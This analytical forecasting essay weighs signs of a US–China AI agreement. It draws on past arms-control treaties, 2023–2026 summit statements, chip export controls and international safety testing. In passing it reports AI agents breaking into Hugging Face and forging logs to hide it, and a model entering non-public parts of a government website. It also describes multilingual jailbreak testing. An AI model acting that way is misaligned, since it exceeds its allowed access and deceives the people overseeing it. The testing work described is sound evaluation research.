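On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the protocol "even with changes", which ended its chances of adoption. Judging by the visible diplomacy, the protocol had looked closer to completion that April than the test ban had in May 1963.

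Three months after the chairman's text appeared, the new Bush administration was still reviewing its policy and had announced no position. Brugger reported in *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time* that press accounts and testimony by two senior officials already suggested a rejection. Mahley (2001) said in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* that the United States had raised its objections since the first sessions in 1995.

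Mahley's main argument was that inspectors would be unlikely to find a secret biological weapons programme. Factories that make the ingredients of chemical weapons need recognisable equipment, and there are few enough of them for governments to declare them all and for inspectors to visit each one regularly. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work, and he estimated that the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant sites. Governments would declare only some sites, and inspectors would visit only some of those. To use invented numbers, if a country had 10,000 relevant sites and declared 500, and inspectors visited 50 of those a year, a secret programme at a randomly chosen site would have a 0.5% chance of a visit that year. A government that wanted to hide a programme would choose an undeclared site, which would get no routine visits.

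Mahley also feared that visits would expose trade secrets and American defences against biological attack, and he doubted that the United States would ratify the text. Supporters replied that an imperfect system would still make cheating riskier. Leonard, another witness, had argued at a congressional hearing two weeks earlier that completing the protocol, despite its flaws, would improve American security.

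American objections may not have been the only obstacle. Mahley quoted delegations that wanted to remove trade-secret protections from the text and abolish the separate export controls some members kept on biological technology. Speaking in favour of Tóth's text carried little risk, because most of the speakers could expect Washington to refuse it. Forecasters should have given more weight to the silence of the United States, whose participation was indispensable, than to the support of 50 other governments.

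### The signs side by side

For each of six signs, the table shows whether it was present and, if so, the earliest of the three dates by which it was visible. "Domestic law" means a national rule that already imposed part of the proposed agreement. "Industry" means support from a leading producer or, for the test ban, from the weapons laboratories.

| Sign | Test ban, 1963 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Biological inspections, 2001 |
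|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' talks on the subject | Present, two years before | Absent | Absent |
| Workable verification | Present except underground, two years before | Present, two years before | Absent |
| Domestic law | Absent | Present, two years before | Absent |
| Industry support | Absent | Present, about one year before | Absent |
| Report by international experts | Present, two years before | Present, one year before | Present, two years before |
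| Recent crisis or shock | Present, three months before | Present, two years before | Absent |

Experts issued a favourable or alarming report in all three negotiations, so such a report does not distinguish the successes from the failure. A complete draft does not distinguish them either. The Soviet Union rejected one in 1962 and signed its equivalent in 1963, the United States rejected one in 2001, and the ozone negotiators still had no settled text three months before they succeeded.

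Only verification and crisis match the outcomes in all three cases. The link with verification makes sense because atmospheric tests were detectable from abroad, and a small group of large companies made most CFCs and already had a reliable system for reporting their output. Crises are harder to interpret because the Cuban crisis pushed the American and Soviet governments towards a test ban, but their earlier halt in testing collapsed during the Berlin crisis of 1961.

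### What three chosen cases cannot show

A perfect match in three cases is weak evidence. If coin flips had filled in the table, each sign would have a one in eight chance of being present in both successes and absent in the failure. With six signs, the chance that at least one would match is 1 − (7/8)<sup>6</sup>, or about 55%, and the chance that two or more would is about 17%.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because these three are well known for how they ended. To estimate a likelihood ratio, a forecaster also needs to know how often the same signs appear in negotiations that fail, and few people study talks that faded away. The test ban history includes one such failure. By the spring of 1960, all three governments had stopped testing, the experts had reported, and the negotiators had narrowed their differences to two main issues for a summit in Paris that May. Then Soviet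 forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance was lost. The signs had been better that April than they were in May 1963, a few months before the treaty was signed.

Hindsight also affects the table's entries. Verification is marked as present for the test ban because the final treaty left out underground tests. In 1961 most observers were asking about a comprehensive ban and would have marked verification as absent. A forecaster today faces the same difficulty, because it may not be clear which part of a subject governments can agree on until they do.

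AI also differs from all three subjects. Fallout crosses borders, inspectors can count missiles, as they did under the INF Treaty, and CFCs came from a limited number of plants, whereas pathogens can grow in ordinary laboratories. AI resembles both groups, because the largest computing centres are few and conspicuous but anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it like any other file. DuPont hoped to sell alternatives to CFCs, but it is unclear what AI companies could sell in place of a restricted model. The main chemicals also stayed the same during the two and a half years it took ozone negotiators to move from a framework to a protocol, while AI developers would replace their leading models several times over a similar period.

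## Statements on AI by the American and Chinese leaders, 2023 to 2026

The test ban and the ozone protocol suggest that talks between leaders are, on their own, weak evidence that an agreement is coming, so a forecaster has to look at what the leaders promised and what their officials did next. American and Chinese presidents have discussed AI since November 2023. Their governments first agreed to talk and later agreed to warn each other about accidents, but neither has promised the other any limit on the models its companies build.

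### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. The White House reported that they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between the two governments. China's readout listed a government dialogue on AI among the results. The two accounts matched, but the leaders had promised only to hold a meeting, which required neither side to give anything up.

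Officials held that meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and it achieved little. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the United States sent technical experts who wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on AI chips. The United States refused to trade chips for safety commitments, so the two delegations had almost nothing to bargain over. In their readouts, the United States raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

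A forecaster who had chosen "official AI talks by mid-2024" as a signpost would have recorded a success but learned very little. A second meeting would have been a better test, as would both countries sending the same kind of official.

At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their readouts, and it remains the clearest statement about AI that the two countries' leaders have made together. Neither government gave up much by agreeing. The United States had already adopted the policy in its 2022 review of nuclear strategy, and few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine. If every government interested in limits on AI would have agreed to the statement, and 90% of other governments would have too, the agreement is only weak evidence of interest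 in limits, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

The Lima statement also did not define "human control". A president with five minutes to approve an AI-recommended strike is formally in control but may have no way to question the recommendation. Neither government offered the other a way to check what its command systems do.

### Why AI returned to the agenda in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, mainly to settle a trade dispute. Two events in 2026 made AI a more urgent issue. Frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that AI could be used to attack American banks at scale. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and forged logs to hide what they had done, as Chen (2026) reports in *Exclusive-US,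 China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*.

The Beijing summit of 14 and 15 May came between these two events. The White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May that the two presidents wanted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that China also used. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that the governments meant different things by the phrase. The American government presented a package of deals, while the Chinese government presented a doctrine for the whole relationship.

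Opinions also differed on what the Beijing summit had done for AI. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited it with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. But weeks earlier, a memo by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed the memo among several hostile American steps. According to Asia Times (2026), the plan for a separate dialogue on AI became public only on 21 July, in a Reuters report.

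### The Washington summit

Chinese officials repeatedly told their American counterparts that they saw the AI talks as a major result of the September summit, according to Chen's sources. This calls for some caution, because a government that needs something to announce will want a dialogue whether or not it wants limits. The American proposals were more practical. The United States wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, and had suggested asking each country's AI companies to police themselves and share information about such attacks.

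The two presidents began the visit far apart on AI. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that on 24 September Xi said AI must always be under human control, while Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Even so, their governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

The White House's September *Fact Sheet* (2026) and the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) both describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel. They differ slightly on the date of the next exchange, which is "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

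The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and named the forum the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Chinese list, published a day later, calls the forum the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and does not mention any agreement about names. The agreement is trivial, but its absence from the Chinese list is a reason for forecasters to be careful with one-sided accounts of important agreements.

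### Who leads the dialogue, and whether it met on time

According to Chen's account of the planning, Bessent leads for the United States. The likely Chinese lead is Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who headed the delegation to trade talks with Bessent in New York on 20 September. The two teams also discussed AI there, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). One of Chen's sources said the Chinese lead could instead be Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates China's technology policy and sits on the Communist Party's top committee.

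These officials are much more senior than those who met in Geneva, and Bessent and He have already negotiated with each other. However, neither is a technical expert, and both also handle tariffs. A trade dispute could easily delay the work on AI, and either side could try to exchange concessions on one issue for concessions on the other. Chen's sources thought Kratsios and China's science minister, Yin Hejun, might also attend, which would make a repeat of the Geneva mismatch less likely.

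It is unclear whether the dialogue met by its November deadline. As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's readout of the leaders' meeting two days later does not mention the dialogue. Trump and Xi did discuss AI at that meeting, which might count as the promised exchange on a generous reading, but not on one that requires a session with its own agenda and delegations.

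The forecast should not change until one side confirms whether the session took place. Suppose the chance of an on-time session was 90% if a binding agreement is coming by 2030 and 70% if none is. Confirmation that the session took place on time would have a likelihood ratio of 1.3 and raise an estimate of 5% to 6.3%. Confirmation that the two sides failed to meet would have a ratio of 0.33 and lower it to 1.7%. A short delay would lower the estimate less than a cancellation, since the timetable for these talks had already shifted in September.

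### What the incident channel leaves undefined

The channel is the most concrete AI agreement between the two governments, but neither has published rules for using it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what kind of notification each side would give. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Bessent has since described the channel as a way for each country to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models.

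Two incidents show how unclear these phrases are. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were American, as was the company. The attack was large and coordinated, which might make it a national security threat, but China was not the victim. In June, another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during an internal exercise. The system belonged to a foreign government, but the harm was small, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. An official could reasonably report both incidents to Beijing, or neither.

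The duty to give notice is just as vague. The governments would have to settle how soon a warning is due, whether it must name the model and the method of attack, and whether the recipient has to reply. A detailed warning is more useful, but a rival also learns from it what the model can do and perhaps how to copy the attack. The channel is supposed to keep either side from mistaking a technical accident for an attack, but Christopher LaRoche fears this could still happen without shared criteria, according to EconoTimes's summary of his argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

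### Three accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Three accounts of their remarks on AI have circulated, and the accounts differ on what the two leaders committed to.

| Account | What it contains | Support from the other government |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's remarks | Agreement that some "joint guardrails" are needed | China's readout does not mention guardrails |
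| China's readout | Xi's call to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | The words are Xi's, and the readout does not record Trump agreeing |
| Bessent's interview on 20 November | Agreement that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI | None in writing |

Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum" rather than "joint". In September Trump had resisted new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, so the phrase marks some change. Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) that he also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting. The two remarks are compatible,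 since guardrails between two countries need not be global. But without details, "joint guardrails" could just be a new name for the dialogue and the channel.

Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, gives China's official account. Xi's sentence about human control repeats almost word for word what he said in Washington eight weeks earlier, so it was predictable whether or not an agreement is on the way. According to the same account, Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence", a list that sounds more like trade than arms control.

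Bessent's claim would be the most important in this section if it were true. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then described a narrower rule, saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human. A ship's defences that fire automatically at an incoming missile would break the rule about any military decision, but probably not the one about major operations. Both armed forces value such defences and would have to give them up under the broader rule, whereas they could accept the narrower one without changing much.

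Voice of America pointed out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. Bessent may well have described a real exchange between the presidents. But after Lima, both governments put a much narrower promise on the same subject in writing, so the lack of any text this time suggests that they had not agreed on wording. Forecasters should treat the claim as a lead to follow up and barely change their estimates because of it.

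### Scoring the statements

The table applies four tests to the whole sequence of statements: how much a statement would harm a government with no interest in an agreement, how specific it is, whether the American and Chinese readouts match, and what happened afterward.

| Statement | Cost | Specificity | Readouts | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Almost none | A dialogue without an agenda | Match | One meeting |
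| Geneva, May 2024 | Low | No agreed result | Differ | No second round under Biden |
| Lima, November 2024 | Low | Narrow and fairly clear | Match | No method for checking it |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Low | A general formula | Same phrase, different meanings | Talks on AI in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | Low until someone uses the channel | A dated meeting and an undefined channel | Match, except on name and date | Unclear |
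| Shenzhen, on human control | Almost none | Very vague | Match only loosely | Too early to judge |
| Shenzhen, Bessent on military AI | Possibly high | Changes within one interview | Found in neither | Nothing in writing |

No statement does well on all four tests. Washington comes closest, because it produced matching texts with a date that outsiders can check. If an agreement by 2030 is coming, the chance of such an announcement in 2026 was perhaps 90%. If none is coming, it was perhaps 60%, since the year's security scares gave both governments their own reasons to want a warning line. The ratio of 1.5 raises a 5% estimate of the chance of an agreement by 2030 to about 7%. The Shenzhen statements add very little, because they came from the same scares and the same round of diplomacy.

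### Whether a channel leads to a treaty

Sceptics have good evidence that the two governments want to manage their rivalry without limiting it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). After the Beijing summit, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) predicted that future meetings would manage tensions and leave the main conflicts unresolved, and the AI talks have fitted that prediction so far. Kratsios, an American official at the centre of AI policy, welcomed the dialogue in September but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", ruling out the outcome optimists hope for.

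Actions outside the meetings also support the sceptics. In early September China joined the United States in signing the Carolina Principles, which discourage rules written specifically for AI. Washington tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected this to test the improvement in relations. Asia Times also found Chinese commentators arguing that Washington had asked for AI talks only because it feared losing its lead.

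The argument for taking the channel seriously is that governments can't limit something until they agree on how to describe it. To run even a modest warning system, officials must decide what counts as a loss of control, who measures it and how quickly a company must tell its own government. A treaty would have to settle the same questions. Singer makes a similar argument for starting with methods of testing models for extreme risks, and thinks the chances are better than in 2024 because both sides now take those risks seriously. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Reuters before the summit that a channel for sharing observations and monitoring incidents would be an important starting point, even if the talks achieved little else.

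There is limited historical support for this view, since the 1963 hotline and the test ban had much the same causes. A channel can also become a substitute for limits. The dialogue therefore deserves more weight if its officials start writing definitions and testing methods that a later agreement could reuse. If they only exchange views twice a year, the sceptics are probably right.

### Statements that would say more

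Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Another call for human control there should not change the forecast, but four other developments would. The table gives illustrative chances that each will happen by the end of 2027, and again starts from a 5% chance of an agreement by 2030.

| Development by the end of 2027 | Chance if an agreement is coming | Chance if none is | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it does not |
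|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joint text on AI, in the same words on both sides | 60% | 15% | 17% | 2.4% |
| A published definition of a reportable incident | 50% | 10% | 21% | 2.8% |
| A notification that one side sends and the other confirms | 40% | 20% | 10% | 3.8% |
| Technical working groups that meet at least twice | 70% | 20% | 16% | 1.9% |

A joint text would end the problem of competing readouts. It could be short, but it should include a commitment that one side could fail to keep, such as reporting an incident within 48 hours. An agreed translation also matters because the two governments understood "strategic stability" differently.

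A definition of incidents would be a telling sign, because each government would have to say in advance which of its own companies' failures it would admit to a rival, and it would get little publicity in return.

An actual notification would be the riskiest of the four for the sender, since it reveals both a failure and a capability. It is still only moderate evidence for a treaty, because a government might send one only to avoid retaliation. A notification also requires an accident, and the two governments might keep the notification secret, so the absence of a public one would lower the estimate by less than the table shows.

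Working groups would be a sign that the two sides have learned from Geneva if the participant list included people who test models on both sides and the same people met a second time. These four developments would probably happen together or not at all, so once one has happened, a second would add less evidence than the table suggests.

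## American chip export controls as a gauge of US–China relations

The record since 2022 gives little support for treating each relaxation of American chip export controls as an improvement in US–China relations, or each new restriction as a deterioration, and adjusting the chance of an AI agreement to match. Export decisions do look like better evidence than summit statements, because they cost money. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, has told investors not to expect any revenue from China. It still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced products.

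### What the controls restrict

A developer that cannot get the best AI chips has to wait longer, spend more or build a weaker model. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has required exporters to get a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The controls also cover chipmaking machines and many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. According to Asia Times, the block on selling ASML's most advanced machines to China began in 2019, three years before the chip controls.

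BIS rates a chip by its "total processing performance", which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The main threshold for a licence is 4,800. In 2022 the controls covered only chips that also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed, so Nvidia sold versions with slower connections in China. BIS dropped the speed condition in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400, for the Chinese market.

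### The record since October 2022

The table sets each move beside what the two governments did about AI in the following six months.

| Date | Move | Direction | AI diplomacy in the next six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips | Tighter | None |
| October 2023 | Revised rule covers the slower-connection chips | Tighter | Woodside agreement to hold AI talks |
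| December 2024 | Controls on the fast memory that AI chips use | Tighter | None |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule creates a worldwide licensing system | Tighter | None |
| April 2025 | H20 exports halted | Tighter | None |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the diffusion rule | Looser | None |
| July 2025 | H20 exports allowed again | Looser | None |
| December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales, but Beijing is reluctant to let companies buy | Looser | Leaders discuss AI in Beijing |
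| July 2026 | Three chip bills enter the Senate's defence bill | Tighter, if enacted | Dialogue and incident channel announced |
| November 2026 | Licences required for remote access to chips | Tighter | Leaders discuss AI in Shenzhen the same day; otherwise too early |
| December 2026 | Senate hearing on smuggling; key senator backs the chip bills | Tighter, if enacted | Too early |

The first eight moves all came from the executive branch, and their six-month windows have ended. AI diplomacy followed one of the five restrictions (20%) and one of the three relaxations (33%). This difference is no evidence of a pattern, because two moves picked at random from the eight would include at least one relaxation 64% of the time.

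The choice of window also matters. Over a full year, two of the three relaxations would count as successes and the third would miss by a day, but both successes would rest on the same event, the Beijing summit of May 2026. The diffusion rule is a doubtful entry anyway, because it mostly concerned countries other than China. President Biden's officials issued it a week before leaving office, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes its withdrawal to protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

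The record suggests that new restrictions do not stop the two governments from talking about AI. The 2023 revision came 29 days before the Woodside summit, and the chip bills entered the Senate text about two months before the Washington summit. The talks might have gone further without the restrictions, but forecasters cannot observe that.

### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026 a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could often rent time on them in another country. A new rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows the centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also covers companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo.

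"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. This threshold would catch any attempt to train a frontier model but allow smaller business uses. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a job between buildings. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American customers. Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

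The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, so the officials responsible probably knew and cared about the summit. Bessent's Treasury was therefore in charge of both talking to China about AI and restricting China's access to it.

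Bessent may have wanted something to trade in the dialogue, or may see no conflict between the two jobs. Right after the summit, he said that the United States needed no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). The two decisions are consistent if the administration aims to keep the newest chips from China while selling it older ones. It could have made both without changing its view of an AI agreement.

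### Megaspeed and the defence bill

The rule also has a domestic explanation. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The scandal concerns Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud computing company, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

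American officials had been looking into Megaspeed long before the current round of AI diplomacy. Nvidia's general counsel told lawmakers that the authorities first asked for related records in late 2024, and BIS made a broader request in May 2025 (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026)). At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." But he also told the senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China (Huang's *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026)). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026)).

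Five days later the department unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive worked on Megaspeed's behalf to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) calls this the administration's most definitive allegation so far that Megaspeed facilitated smuggling. The Senate committee also wants Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he declines.

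A scandal like this makes tighter controls likely whatever the two governments intend to do about AI. If the scandal made a rule on remote access 80% likely in futures without an agreement and 70% likely in futures with one, the likelihood ratio would be 0.875, and seeing the rule would lower a 5% estimate of the chance of an agreement only to 4.4%.

Congress may go further. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal summarises them:

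- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make Commerce require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

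*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) notes that Congress was pushing these bills while the Trump administration was loosening some controls. Forecasters should therefore treat Congress and the administration as separate actors. If the ban becomes law around the end of 2026, the president could not offer China Blackwell chips before the middle of 2028 without Congress's approval. This would make a bargain over chips less likely in the near term, but it would make any later relief more credible because Congress would have had to accept it.

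### Why the sign is ambiguous

The US may relax chip controls because relations with China have improved or because companies have lobbied successfully. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop an earlier chip bill from the defence package. Senator Jim Banks told Huang at the December hearing that the company had spent $5 million on the effort.

An example with invented numbers shows how much lobbying weakens the evidence from a relaxation of export controls. Suppose a diplomatic thaw produces a relaxation in 30% of futures with an AI agreement and 10% of those without. If nothing else could cause one, a relaxation would be three times as likely with an agreement as without, and seeing one would raise a 5% estimate of the chance of an agreement to 14%. Now suppose lobbying independently produces a relaxation in 40% of futures of either kind. A relaxation then occurs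 in 58% of futures with an agreement and 46% of those without. That makes it 1.26 times as likely with an agreement, so seeing one raises the estimate only to 6.2%.

New restrictions are just as hard to interpret. They may anger Beijing enough to end the talks, or they may give Washington something to trade. They also slow China's AI development, which could make an agreement more or less likely. As China falls further behind, it has more reason to want limits on everyone, but the United States has less reason to accept them. China would also have grounds to suspect that American safety proposals were meant to preserve the gap. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, which suggests that a wide gap can be an obstacle to agreement. But this is only one case, and the gap in AI is harder to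 measure than the gap in missiles was.

### The "chips for safety" bargain

The controls would bear most directly on an AI agreement if the United States eased them in return for China accepting stronger safety measures. The United States turned down such a trade at Geneva in 2024, and Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that it should refuse again. He also considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable.

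Singer instead proposes a narrow conversation about extreme risks, which he argues both countries have an interest in managing. If he is right, the United States does not need to offer chips for cooperation that China should want anyway, and offering them might encourage Beijing to hold out for more. China could also keep the chips after breaking its promises, and the United States has no agreed way to find out whether it had broken them.

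The best argument for the bargain is that if the United States is going to relax the controls anyway, it could at least ask for something that makes AI safer. It already sells China chips and gets no AI commitments in return. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the decision to resume H20 sales was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. When Trump allowed H200 sales that December, he asked for 25% of the revenue for the US government.

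Supporters of a bargain can also answer the problem of timing by proposing that the United States deliver chips in instalments and stop if China broke the agreement. For example, if the United States released 200,000 chips in eight equal quarterly lots and discovered a violation after the first, China would have gained 25,000 chips and lost the other 175,000. Renting out computing power would be safer still, because an operator can cut off a customer immediately. The remote-access rule could help, since it requires a licence for this kind of service, and BIS could in principle grant one on condition that the Chinese developer let outsiders test the models it trained.

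This is a reasonable answer on enforcement, but it still depends on detecting violations, and a Chinese government that valued independence might not accept a supply that Washington could cut off at will. The bargain also has little support in either country. Scott said at the hearing that the door to China "must be locked" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Before the September summit, the Chinese columnist Chen Xia told Asia Times that it would probably produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American compromise on export controls.

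### Rare earths and self-sufficiency

China can retaliate by restricting exports of metals. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets for cars, weapons and factory equipment. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, which are used in chips, one day after Washington tightened its chip controls. In April 2025, during the tariff dispute, it began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths. It announced much wider controls that October but, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, suspended them for a year.

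American restraint on chips is therefore also weak evidence about cooperation on AI. Washington may hold back a new control because it fears losing its supply of magnets, and it may relax an old one for the same reason, as Lutnick's account of the H20 decision suggests. The United States can obtain only so much in return for chip concessions, and so far it has obtained minerals and revenue.

Beijing also wants to rely less on American chips. It has been reluctant to let companies buy the H200, and by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the chip under licence. Asia Times found a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs would only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. Some Chinese developers already use fewer chips by training their models partly on the outputs of American ones, or by building models that use only part of their network for each question.

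The scale of the smuggling suggests that the controls have not failed, because companies usually smuggle chips only when they need them. Beijing may want American chips while it works towards independence from them. If so, the chips will become less useful as a bargaining tool as Chinese manufacturers improve. A separate Chinese supply chain would also make it harder for outsiders to count the chips covered by an agreement.

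### Which chip decisions would be informative

The clearest sign would be a loosening of chip controls that both governments tie in writing to a commitment on AI. An example would be a licence that lets a Chinese developer rent chips abroad in return for joint testing of its models. Lobbying or a dispute over magnets could explain looser controls, but not the testing condition. If such a deal has a 15% chance of appearing by the end of 2027 when an agreement is coming by 2030, and a 1% chance when none is, then seeing one would raise a 5% estimate of an agreement to 44%. Seeing none would lower the estimate only to 4.3%, because the two governments could reach an agreement without trading chips for it.

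A broad deal between the two countries that left the chip controls alone would also change the forecast, in a direction that depends on what the deal said about AI. If China accepted specific duties, such as reporting serious incidents within a fixed time, it would have done so without the concession it wanted in Geneva, which would support Singer's view that shared fear is enough. If such a deal had a 20% chance of happening when an international AI agreement is coming and a 5% chance when one is not, the estimate would rise to 17%. A deal that covered tariffs, farm goods and minerals but offered only another general phrase about AI would fit Chen Xia's prediction much better. With chances of 40% and 60% respectively, the estimate would fall to 3.4%.

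Two nearer decisions are also signposts. The first is the final text of the defence bill, which could let the president lift the chip ban in exchange for verified limits on AI, though none of the provisions reported in early December does this. The second is how BIS treats data centres that serve Chinese companies when the 90 days run out on 17 February 2027. Licences with AI safety conditions that China publicly accepted would be the first evidence that the two governments were using chips to bargain over AI itself, while licences granted quietly to please the operators would be little evidence of this.

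## China's part in international safety testing

A trade of chips for joint testing would need tests that the US and Chinese governments both accept, and they have never agreed on any. The United States and nine other members of an international network have worked on common methods since 2024, but China is not a member. It has set up its own testing bodies, and in July 2026 one of them invited organisations around the world to work with it.

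### How a joint test works

In joint testing, bodies from several countries evaluate AI models and share their methods or results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes one such exercise. Testing bodies from eight countries and the European Union started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. They translated these into nine other languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore's institute put the prompts to two open-weight models, which anyone can download. A third AI model graded each answer as acceptable or not under written criteria. Speakers of each language then checked the grades and corrected any they disagreed with.

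Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though within about 10–15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In Mandarin and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions. The AI grader was good enough for a first pass, but the testers concluded that people still had to check subtle cases.

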